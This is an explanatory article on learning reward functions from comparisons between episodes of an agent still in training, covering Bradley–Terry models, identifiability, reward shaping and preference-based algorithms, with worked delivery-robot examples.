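# Learning a reward function from comparisons between episodes while the policy is still being trained

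## Inferring an objective from an agent that is still learning

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour or from people's judgements of behaviour. A reward function scores what an agent does, and the agent tries to maximise that score. Most reward learning methods learn from agents that already know their task. Inferring the reward function is harder when the agent is still in training, because much of what it does is wrong by the standard of that function.

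A delivery robot is learning to drive through a small town. On run 3 it might circle a block until its time runs out, and on run 20 it might run into a sheep. By run 90 it usually finds the address, but by a long route. A person watching cannot write down a score that would make the robot drive well, but she can say which of two runs was better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) built a grid version of such a task and set the score themselves. The agent moves one cell at a time north, south, east or west. It gains 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep, and either event ends the run. A cell of plain road subtracts 1 point and a cell of brick subtracts 2, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1.

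Real tasks seldom come with a list of weights for everything that matters. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver considers following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, choice of lane and other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not trust themselves to assign a weight to each factor.

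### Terms

The standard description of a task like this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s (where the robot is), a set of actions a, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to end is an episode, and its record of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is a trajectory. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

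G(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

The expected return J(π) is the average of G(τ) over the episodes that π produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest J.

Many methods suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a). In the delivery grid φ would record whether a move reached the destination, hit a sheep, crossed plain road, crossed brick, met a coin or met a roadblock, and the reward weights would be w = (50, −50, −1, −2, 1, −1). Since the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum:

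J(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) | π]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the feature expectations of the policy. Suppose a half-trained robot delivers in 60% of its episodes, meets a sheep in the other 40%, and on average crosses 20 cells of plain road and 5 of brick. Without discounting, its expected return is 30 − 20 − 20 − 10 = −20. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected return under any weights, so inferring the weights requires looking at how policies differ in μ.

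Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to find a policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and a decision process whose reward is missing, and looks for a reward that explains the behaviour.

### Taking a beginner for an expert

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for behaviour that is already optimal. Applying that assumption to an agent that is still learning causes trouble even in the smallest possible example.

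Suppose the town has a single fork. The road on the left leads to the address, the field on the right leads to the sheep, and going left is worth 2.2 points more. The robot doesn't know this at first. In its first fifty episodes it goes right 35 times and left 15 times; in the next fifty it goes left 45 times and right 5. An observer, who sees what the robot does but hears no verdicts on it, tries to infer the reward. If the observer assumes the robot is strictly optimal, they must conclude that left and right are worth exactly the same, because an optimal agent takes both only if it is indifferent between them.

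Many later methods allow for slips. They assume a Boltzmann policy, π(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)), where β sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it almost never errs. With two actions the formula turns counts straight into a reward difference:

R(left) − R(right) = (1/β) · ln(n_left / n_right)

With β = 1, the first fifty episodes give an estimate of ln(15/35) = −0.85, so the observer concludes that the robot prefers the sheep field. The last fifty give ln(45/5) = 2.20, which is correct. All hundred give ln(60/40) = 0.41, which has the right sign but is less than a fifth of the correct value.

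More data of the same kind would not help, because a thousand early episodes in the same proportions yield the same estimate of −0.85, only with more confidence. The problem is the model of the agent. Boltzmann noise accounts for careless choices but not for an agent that has not yet found out what lies to the right, so the observer mistakes ignorance for preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes the same problem for a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before discovering a liking for thrillers. A recommender that took this sampling at face value would infer a broad and rather odd set of preferences.

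Abbeel and Ng had already dropped the demand that the demonstrator be optimal. They ask only for a policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, and with weights no longer than 1 this gives

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching the features, without trying to recover the true weights, as the practical way to handle an ambiguous reward. This works well when the demonstrations come from a good driver, but poorly when they come from the robot's first fifty episodes. Because the inequality holds in both directions, a policy that closely matches those episodes will also head for the sheep about seven times in ten.

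The early episodes are still useful. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in terms of a "learner" and an "observer", and note that a learner's mistakes can show what to avoid, which a flawless demonstration never does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) keeps both roles and identifies the demonstrator's changing policy as the difference from classical IRL. If an agent's trips into a field drop from thirty-five to five, that is strong evidence that its objective discourages entering the field. But using this evidence requires knowing which of the two pieces of behaviour is better.

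### An evaluator's verdicts and the order in time

That knowledge can come from an evaluator, a person or program that compares episodes and states a preference. The woman watching the robot is one. She never has to say that a sheep costs 50 points; she only has to prefer run 90 to run 20. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one episode a logistic function of the difference in return:

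P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If both runs reach the address, one over eight cells of plain road (return 42) and the other over six of plain road and two of brick (return 40), the model gives the first run an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Equal returns give each run a 50% chance, and a gap of ten points makes the higher-return run almost certain to win. Learning the reward means finding the R that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the sum of −log σ(G(winner) − G(loser)) over all the compared pairs.

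The model assumes that one hidden score underlies every choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning for language models, lists two ways people violate this assumption: a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison, and different people may want different things. Pairwise choices alone are not enough to sort a mixed group of people by what they want. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the assumption is false, the fit settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch between distributions), averaged over pairs according to how often each appears. If the evaluator sees mostly clumsy early runs, the reward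 will therefore be fitted mostly to those.

Knox and colleagues object to the formula for a different reason. They argue that people judge a short clip by how good the decisions were and where the clip leaves the agent, rather than just adding up the reward inside it. This objection is weaker for whole episodes, because the return model and their alternative give the same probabilities when both episodes start in the same state, run to a terminal state and have deterministic transitions.

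The other source of information is the order of the episodes, which requires no human judgment. If the robot is improving, run 90 is probably better than run 20 because it came later, and the observer can feed that pair into the same formula as though a person had chosen run 90. Seita's essay *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* explains how one method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), accepts rankings either from human raters or from each trajectory's position in the training history. A hundred episodes contain 4,950 pairs, more than most people would be willing to compare, but timestamps can label all of them automatically.

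Learning from the timestamps relies on the monotonic-improvement assumption that each of the learner's policies has a higher expected return than the one before, J(πₖ₊₁) > J(πₖ) for every k. Methods differ in how much of this assumption they need. Even when it holds in full, a late episode can have a lower return than an early one by chance, because the assumption is about the expected returns of policies.

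Timestamps can't substitute for the evaluator's choices because the two are evidence of different things. The evaluator's choices show what the evaluator wants, but the learner may be pursuing something else. The order of episodes in time shows, at most, what the learner is getting better at. If a robot grows steadily better at collecting coins and forgets the parcels it should deliver, its episodes would repeatedly lose comparisons made by a human judge, while an observer using the timestamps would correctly infer that it is after coins.

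Labels from an evaluator and labels from training order also have different kinds of errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an evaluator makes occasional mistakes, mostly on close pairs, and these average out over a large sample. When a learner gets worse for twenty episodes, ranking later episodes above earlier ones mislabels the pairs within that stretch in the same direction, and collecting more episodes from that stretch only repeats the error.

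### What stays hidden

No amount of data can distinguish some reward functions from each other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together the reward functions that would generate exactly the same data. A method can at best identify the right group. Whether that is enough depends on how the reward function will be used. If all the members of the group have the same optimal policies, someone who only wants a good policy can use any of them.

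The simplest example of ambiguity in IRL is a reward that is zero everywhere. Jacq and colleagues note that it explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it. Comparisons and improvement both rule it out, because under a zero reward each episode in a pair has a 50% chance of being preferred, and no policy can have a strictly higher expected return than another.

Comparisons determine the scale of the reward function only if the evaluator's reliability, β, is known. Tripling every reward triples every return and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the evaluator prefers episode τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(β[G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)]), where G is the return, her choices determine only the product of β and the reward. The data therefore can't distinguish a careful evaluator judging small differences in return from a careless one judging large differences.

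Noise of a known strength is useful because how often a judge errs on a pair shows how far apart the two returns are. A judge who never errs reveals only their order. Knox and colleagues give an example where the order is not enough. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a win or a loss of 10 with equal chances. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9, yet in both cases a perfect judge ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

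Rankings by training time also give an order without a known β. Comparing whole policies by their expected returns is better in principle, because an expected return already includes both the prize and the loss, weighted by their probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete ordering of such gambles determines the reward up to scale and a harmless form of reward shaping, except on transitions that can never occur. However, a learner provides only the few policies it passes through during training.

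**Reward shaping.** Choose any function Φ of the states, called a potential, and add the change in potential to the reward at each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of n steps the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only the two ends:

G′(τ) = G(τ) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If terminal states have potential zero, or if the episode goes on forever with γ below 1, the end term vanishes, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. The value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that potential-based additions and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best actions without further knowledge of the environment.

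Two bonuses for the delivery robot show the difference. The first sets Φ to minus the distance to the address, with γ = 1. A step towards the address then earns 1 extra point and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth gains nothing. The second gives 3 points for each step closer and deducts nothing for a step back. One step forward and one back over plain road then loses 2 points for the steps and earns 3 from the bonus, so the robot does best by going back and forth forever.

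Ambiguity due to shaping is not always harmless. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that episodes cut off in arbitrary states keep the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where the agent stopped and can change the optimal policy. The shaping term can also fail to cancel when the environment's transition dynamics change. The reward that Jacq and colleagues recover has a shaping term containing the expected potential of the next state, and that expectation is taken under the original dynamics.

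Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in at least two cases. If all episodes have n steps and there is no discounting, it raises each return by cn and changes nothing else. In a discounted task that never ends, it is a case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

When episodes differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step can reverse which episode has the higher return. A delivery that crosses nine cells of plain road takes ten steps and returns 41, while one that wanders over sixty cells takes 61 steps and returns −10. Adding 2 points per step changes the returns to 61 and 112, so the robot now earns more by taking the longer route. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning, shows the same effect in a task with three states. The agent can move between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end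 the episode. It should avoid the third state for as long as it can if every reward is +1, and enter it at once if every reward is −1.

The same thing happens in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a method that rewards a learner for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from a demonstrator's. When rewards were always positive, the learner failed in every environment and its episodes ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked in environments where only success could end an episode. Where failure could also end it, the learner often finished early without completing the task.

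Comparisons can determine the constant only if the clips or episodes differ in length. Between two clips of equal length, the constant cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and Knox and colleagues found that agents trained on rewards learned this way performed catastrophically in grid worlds whose episodes vary in length. It does not cancel between the two whole deliveries above. Their difference in return is 51 under the true reward and −51 under the shifted one, so a single comparison is strong evidence against one of the two rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding synthetic comparisons in which one clip ends before the other led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset tried. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes a related repair, letting every finished episode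 continue in an end state where the reward is exactly zero.

While an agent is still learning, the length of its episodes is often part of the evidence about its objective. The delivery robot's successful runs get shorter as it improves, while a robot learning to balance stays up longer. An observer who trims all episodes to clips of equal length, as Seita's essay suggests for T-REX, discards the clearest sign of whether the objective penalizes or rewards longer episodes.

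## Finding reward weights by comparing policies (2006 onward)

An evaluator who prefers one policy to another rules out every reward under which the other policy would have had the higher return. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is w·μ(π), so "policy 1 is better than policy 2" becomes a constraint on the weights:

w·(μ₁ − μ₂) > 0

The weight vectors that satisfy the constraint lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Neither policy has to be good. If the evaluator prefers a delivery robot that meets the sheep in 40% of its episodes to an earlier version that met the sheep in 70%, the resulting constraint is as valid as one from a pair of expert drivers, even though both versions of the robot perform poorly.

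Da Silva, Costa and Lima based a method on this inequality in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (2006). The method replaces the optimal demonstrator of classical IRL with an evaluator, who does not have to know how to do the task.

### The Incremental Feasibility Algorithm

The algorithm maintains the set of all weight vectors that agree with the answers so far. At the start, this set contains every vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale. (If the features are all undesirable, the signs flip.) With three features the set is a triangle. Each round then has four steps:

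1. Find the corners of the current set.
2. For each corner, treat its weights as if they were the true ones, and compute the optimal policy and the feature expectations of that policy.
3. For each pair of corners, show the evaluator the two vectors of feature expectations and ask which is better. The answer gives a new constraint, w·(μ′ − μ″) > 0 or < 0, or an equality if the evaluator is indifferent.
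4. Discard the constraints that add nothing to those already in force. If none are left, stop and return the set. Otherwise keep one of them, forget the rest and start again with the smaller set.

Suppose a robot can leave a building by three routes. The first takes 4 steps and passes 2 doors, the second takes 6 steps and passes 1 door, and the third takes 10 steps and passes no doors. Each step has a penalty of a, and each door has a penalty of 1 − a. The evaluator uses a = 0.3, but the robot isn't given this value. The 4-step route is best if only steps are penalized (a = 1), and the 10-step route is best if only doors are (a = 0). The robot asks the evaluator to compare these two routes. Their total penalties under a = 0.3 are 2.6 and 3.0, so the evaluator prefers the 4-step route, which implies a > 1/4.

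At the new corner, a = 1/4, the 6-step route has the lowest total. The robot compares it with the 4-step route, and the evaluator prefers the 6-step route because its total is 2.5 rather than 2.6. This implies a < 1/3. The algorithm then stops because the 6-step route is optimal over the remaining range. Two answers were enough to find the best route, but they only narrow the weight of a step to between 1/4 and 1/3.

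Da Silva and colleagues prove that if some linear reward orders all policies as the evaluator does, then every weight vector the algorithm returns has an optimal policy that the evaluator ranks at least as high as any other. They do not prove that the weights are close to the true ones.

### Three rescue robots

The difference matters when weights learned on one robot are used on another. Da Silva and colleagues tested this in a simulated building where a robot must carry a victim to an exit. The Crawler robot runs on tracks, climbs stairs and can push doors open. The Puller can push or pull doors but can't climb stairs. The Walker can't climb stairs or open doors. Three features count steps, doors and staircases, since carrying an injured person through narrow doorways or over stairs can worsen the injuries.

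A program acted as the evaluator, using one of two hidden weight vectors for steps, doors and stairs. With weights of (−0.10, −0.15, −0.75), some doors are worth crossing as short cuts, and with (−0.10, −0.30, −0.60), none are. The Walker finished after 3 queries for either objective. The Crawler needed 15 queries for the objective that favours short cuts and 10 for the other, and the Puller needed 28 and 15 respectively.

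Each robot's final estimate was the average of the corners of its remaining set. The Walker's estimate was about a third for every feature, the same as at the start. The Puller and the Crawler came close to the true ratio of door cost to step cost. They estimated 1.5 and 1.6 when it was 1.5, and 2.8 and 3.8 when it was 3. Their weights for stairs were far off, but this did no harm in that building, because a robot in the rooms where stairs matter has to take some staircase whatever it does.

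Each robot then trained on the weights that the others had learned. These are the returns for the objective under which no door is worth crossing, measured with the true weights (closer to zero is better):

| Source of the weights | Walker | Puller | Crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
| Learned by the Walker | −0.774 | −0.870 | −0.793 |
| Learned by the Puller | −0.774 | −0.768 | −0.681 |
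| Learned by the Crawler | −0.774 | −0.774 | −0.681 |

With the weights learned from the Walker, the Puller did 13% worse and the Crawler 16% worse. The Walker never opens a door, so no comparison between two of its policies could show how large the penalty for a door is. With the Crawler's weights, the Puller also did worse, but by less than 1%. Under this objective the Crawler's best policy never goes through a door, and its comparisons ended before the door penalty was precise enough for the Puller. Comparisons determine only the weights that affect the choices of the robot whose policies are compared. The same limit applies to a learner early in training, whose policies may not yet differ in some feature that will matter later.

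### What the algorithm requires

The evaluator has to answer without error. In the example of the three routes, a wrong answer to the first question would have implied a < 1/4, which excludes the true value of 0.3, and no later answer could restore that value. The evaluator also has to judge by the same features as the robot and combine them linearly. Finally, the evaluator compares feature expectations, which describe a whole policy, whereas a person watching a robot sees single episodes.

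The other requirement is computing time. Every corner requires an optimal policy, which in reinforcement learning means a complete training run, and the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. Da Silva and colleagues suggest starting each run from the previous solution. The evaluator therefore sees policies that are fully trained for the wrong reward, not half-trained ones. Half-trained policies would give equally valid constraints, but the proof that the algorithm stops in the right place relies on optimal policies.

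### Ranking each new policy against earlier ones

That computation is impractical in swarm robotics, where many small robots work together. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) points out that the computing time needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and that manufacturing differences between the robots make the simulation inaccurate. Nobody can demonstrate the task either, because it is hard to know what one robot should do for the swarm to succeed. But a person can still watch the swarm and judge whether its behavior has improved.

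In their method, the robot runs a policy and the expert ranks it among all the policies so far. A program fits weights to the ranking, and the robot searches for a new policy that scores well under those weights. After t policies the archive holds t(t − 1)/2 ordered pairs. The fit solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ, subject to w·(μᵢ − μⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which i beat j

The 1 on the right requires a clear margin between winner and loser. The slack ξᵢⱼ allows the fit to violate a constraint, with a penalty weighted by C. A wrong answer can therefore distort the weights, but it can't permanently exclude the true ones the way it does in the Incremental Feasibility Algorithm.

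Nobody has to design the features, because a clustering program groups the readings of the robot's sensors and motors into typical situations, and μ records the fraction of time that a policy spends in each. Akrour and colleagues point out that the weight of a situation can go up and down during training. The weights describe what separated the better policies from the worse ones among those the expert has seen so far, so weights from the first ten policies may reflect how to stop failing more than how to do the task well.

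A situation the robot has never met has a weight of zero, so the fitted score doesn't reward finding new situations. The robot therefore adds a bonus for policies that differ from everything in the archive. The bonus grows after a success and shrinks after a run of failures.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had eight infrared sensors and had to cross a maze, with a program standing in for the expert. The robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when it searched without fitted weights and sent every candidate to the expert. In a task where two robots had to explore together, the fitted weights reduced the number of rankings about tenfold. They didn't help in a 4 × 4 grid, where searching only for novelty found the best policy sooner. The advantage also depended heavily on the choice of features, and it disappeared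 when the method fitted a score to the parameters of the robot's neural network instead of its behaviour.

**One answer per policy.** In *APRIL* (2012), the same three researchers cut the expert's work to a single question about each new policy: is it better than the best one so far? The answer carries at most one bit, so it matters which policy the robot shows. They choose the one with the highest expected utility of selection,

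EUS(new) = E_w[max(w·u_new, w·u_best)]

where u is the feature vector of a demonstration and the average runs over all weights that agree with the earlier answers. A policy that is sure to lose adds nothing, because the maximum is then just the score of the current best. A policy scores highly if a good share of the plausible weights put it well ahead. The average is too expensive to compute exactly, so APRIL replaces it with two fits of the kind above, one that assumes the new policy wins and one that assumes it loses.

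APRIL was tested on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets the drug dose each month, and on the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to get up a hill. A program again compared the policies in place of a person. In both tasks, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) after about 15 comparisons. IRL needed only 2 iterations for the treatment and 7 for the car, but it started from an expert's demonstration.

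The mountain car also shows a weakness of using fractions of time as features. The aim is to finish quickly, so every situation along the way should have a negative weight. But the fractions always sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change any comparison, just as it doesn't between clips of equal length. Akrour and colleagues mention the discounted time spent in each situation as an alternative, which would keep the length of the episode in the data.

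**Allowing for mistakes.** *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, adds an explicit model of the evaluator's errors. Let z be the true difference in score between two demonstrations. If z is larger than a threshold δ, the evaluator always answers correctly. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls in a straight line, to 50% at z = 0. The program doesn't know δ and treats every value between 0 and M as equally likely. Averaging over them gives

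P(correct) = ½ + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / z)), for 0 < z ≤ M

With M = 1, the evaluator is right 92% of the time at z = 0.5 and 67% of the time at z = 0.1. A surprising answer now makes a weight vector less probable without ruling it out, unless the answer contradicts a difference larger than M.

Akrour and colleagues tried this in a grid of 25 cells with a simulated user, and varied both the user's real M and the M that the program assumed. When the program assumed a less reliable user than it had, the user made more mistakes. Their explanation is that a program that underestimates the user learns slowly from each answer and keeps showing poor demonstrations, which are hard to tell apart. If the program assumes that a competent user is reliable, it soon has better demonstrations to show, and these are easier to compare. An evaluator's error rate therefore depends partly on how training is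 going. It tends to be high at the start, when everything the learner does is about equally bad, and can rise again at the end, when everything is about equally good.

Balancing a pole on a cart took 2 comparisons on average, keeping a simulated bicycle upright took 15, and the grid took about 30. A Nao humanoid robot learned to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons when the task had 13 states and after 24 when it had 20.

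### The perceptron step

All of these methods solve a new optimisation problem after each answer. It is cheaper to keep a single weight vector and move it a little each time. Write φ(τ) for the total features of an episode, and Δφ for the features of the preferred episode minus those of the other. The preferred episode should have the higher score, so w·Δφ should be positive. The direction in which w·Δφ grows fastest is Δφ itself, which suggests the update

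w ← w + Δφ

This update raises the score difference by ‖Δφ‖². Shivaswamy and Joachims call it the preference perceptron in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). In their setting, a system shows the result it currently scores highest, and the user replies with a slightly better one, which need not be the best possible. For example, a search engine might show a ranking, and the user's clicks imply a slightly different one.

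To analyse the method, they measure how much of the available improvement the user delivers. Let U be the user's true utility, y the result shown, ȳ the user's reply and y* the best possible result. The reply is α-informative, for some α between 0 and 1, if

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y*) − U(y)) − ξ

With ξ = 0, the reply closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the optimum. A positive ξ covers replies that fall short of this, including replies that are worse than what the system showed. The average regret after T rounds, meaning the average of U(y*) − U(y), then satisfies

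regret ≤ (1 / αT) · Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where w* is the true weight vector and R is the largest length a feature vector can have. With R and ‖w*‖ equal to 1 and α = 0.5, perfect feedback guarantees a regret of at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. If the slack averages 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.1, however long the process runs. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

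The proof compares w·w* with the length of w. Each update adds the true improvement U(ȳ) − U(y) to w·w*, so this product is the sum of the improvements. The system showed the result with the highest score under w, so w·Δφ is zero or negative, and each step adds at most 4R² to ‖w‖². After T steps, ‖w‖ is therefore at most 2R√T. Since w·w* can't exceed ‖w‖·‖w*‖, the improvements sum to at most 2R√T·‖w*‖. The α-informative condition then gives a bound on regret.

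This argument can fail while the policy is still being trained. The policy may not yet be the best one under the current weights, so the preferred episode may already have the higher score. Then w·Δφ is positive, the length of w can grow faster than √T, and the guarantee no longer applies. The bound is also on the quality of the results, so it can hold while the weights stay far from w*.

Poor results seem to be less of a problem for the user. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who answered questions with Google, some of whom unknowingly saw the top ten results in reverse order. The ranking implied by a student's clicks was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, and the feedback stayed accurate when the results were bad. A worse ranking is easier to improve, though it may make good pages harder to find.

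Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied the perceptron step to a two-armed Baxter robot at a grocery checkout. The score has weights for pairs of properties, such as something sharp passing close to something fragile, so what the robot learns from a knife and a vase can apply to other objects. The robot ranks several ways of moving an item. The user either clicks on the first one that is better than the top-ranked one, or takes hold of the arm and moves one point of the path. Moving the arm helps when the robot's top candidates are all bad but already in the right order, because clicking can only choose among paths the robot produces.

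Jain and colleagues covered 16 checkout tasks this way. A longer version, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), adds 35 household tasks and a second robot, and reports that users could train the robots in a few minutes. Users watched each movement in a simulator first, because early proposals could be far from what they wanted.

### The logistic step

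The perceptron moves by the full Δφ whether the comparison was a surprise or not. The Bradley–Terry model gives a step that depends on the surprise. Let p = σ(w·Δφ) be the probability that the current weights assign to the choice the evaluator actually made. The loss for this choice is −log p, and its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − p)Δφ. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η is therefore

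w ← w + η(1 − p)Δφ

The weights hardly change if the model already assigned the answer a probability of 99%, and they change by almost the full ηΔφ if it assigned a probability near zero. Neural reward models train on the same loss, with the gradient of a network replacing Δφ in the update.

Take a robot with two features, deliveries and collisions, whose true weights are (1, −2). It records three episodes:

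- A has 2 deliveries and 3 collisions, for a true return of −4.
- B has 3 deliveries and 1 collision, for a true return of 1.
- C has 4 deliveries and 2 collisions, for a true return of 0.

The weights start at w = (0, 0), with η = 0.5. The evaluator prefers B to A, so Δφ = (1, −2). With zero weights, p = 0.5, and the step is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1, −2), which gives w = (0.25, −0.5). The evaluator then prefers B to C, so Δφ = (−1, −1). With the updated weights, w·Δφ = 0.25 and p = 0.56, and the step of 0.5 × 0.44 × (−1, −1) moves the weights to about (0.03, −0.72).

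These weights give A a score of −2.09, B −0.63 and C −1.31. All three episodes are in the right order, but the ratio between the weights is badly wrong. One collision now cancels the reward from 23 deliveries, when it should cancel the reward from 2. After the first step, the weights were exactly proportional to the true ones, but only because B − A happened to point in the same direction as the true weights. A later update then moved them away from the true ratio, even though it used a correct answer.

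The new ratio is consistent with the data. If deliveries have a positive weight, the two answers imply only that a collision lowers the return by more than a delivery raises it, and any ratio above 1 orders the three episodes correctly. Only a different kind of episode would reveal the error. Suppose the robot later makes 10 deliveries with 4 collisions, for a true return of 2. This is its best episode so far, but the learned weights score it at −2.56, below all the others.

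If the evaluator prefers this episode to B, Δφ is (7, 3), so another step at the same η goes too far and gives collisions a positive weight. In practice, a program uses smaller steps and goes through all the stored comparisons many times. It also has to limit the length of w, because if some weights fit every answer, scaling them up always improves the fit and w grows without bound.

Applying the perceptron step to the same two answers gives weights of (1, −2) and then (0, −3), so deliveries end up with no value. Coactive learning would not have made the second update, because under (1, −2) the robot would have shown B, its highest-scoring episode, and the evaluator would have had nothing better to offer. If the labels had come from the chronological order of the episodes (A, B, C), C would have beaten B and the second step would have gone in the opposite direction.

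### How much one comparison reveals

The Fisher information measures how sharply data can pin down a parameter. Summed over all comparisons, its inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison contributes

I(w) = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the evaluator is equally likely to choose either episode, and it is near zero when the choice is almost certain. The matrix ΔφΔφᵀ contains information only about the direction Δφ, so the comparison gives no information about changes to the weights that leave w·Δφ the same. Determining all the weights for k features therefore requires at least k comparisons in different directions. If a learner spends a long period of training only reducing its collisions, comparisons between its policies from that period give information about the weight of a collision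 but none about the weight of a delivery.

The size of Δφ matters because it enters squared. Suppose the robot improves from A towards B in small steps, so that two successive policies differ by only a fraction of (1, −2). Under the true weights, the information along that direction is p(1 − p)‖Δφ‖²:

| Share of the way from A to B | Gap in return | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
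| All of it | 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 |
| One half | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.088 |
| One tenth | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.012 |
| One hundredth | 0.05 | 51.2% | 0.0001 |

About 700 comparisons between policies a hundredth of the way apart would give as much information as one comparison between policies half the way apart. The answers to such close comparisons are nearly random, and even a correct answer adds little because it is compatible with almost any weights. Very distant pairs are also less informative, because the answer is already known. For differences along a fixed direction, the information peaks at a gap in return of about 2.4, where the evaluator is right about 92% of the time.

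Gradient training usually changes a policy by small amounts, so comparing each policy with its immediate predecessor provides little information. Preference-based policy learning ranks each new policy against the whole archive of earlier policies, which includes some that differ more from it. Comparing each new policy only with the best one so far works well while the learner is improving quickly, but becomes less informative as training levels off.

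Comparing random pairs of episodes also produces many redundant comparisons. In *Iterative Cost Learning from Different Types of Human Feedback*, Arenz and Neumann combined two expert demonstrations with comparisons in an 8 × 8 grid where every cell had a random reward. They generated the episodes with a policy that picks actions at random, and treated each comparison as a linear constraint. With 10,000 comparisons, only about 60 of the constraints affected the solution, because the rest already followed from the demonstrations and the other constraints. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation of the approach, and presents methods that choose each question based on how much information its answer is expected to provide.

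### Fitting weights without running a policy

If the learner's own episodes make poor questions for the evaluator, imagined episodes can be used instead. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method for this called EARS. First, two language models, one playing a stakeholder in the task and the other a facilitator, together produce a short list of features and a plausible range for each feature's total over an episode. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. EARS then draws points at random from these ranges and treats each point as the feature totals Φ of an imagined episode. The evaluator compares two such episodes that differ in at most two features.

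When the answers are error-free, EARS fits the weights by solving a linear program. It finds w such that w·(Φ_winner − Φ_loser) ≥ ε for every comparison with a winner and the corresponding product is zero for every tie, with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. These are essentially the 2006 constraints with a margin ε. When the answers are noisy, EARS minimises the Bradley–Terry loss instead.

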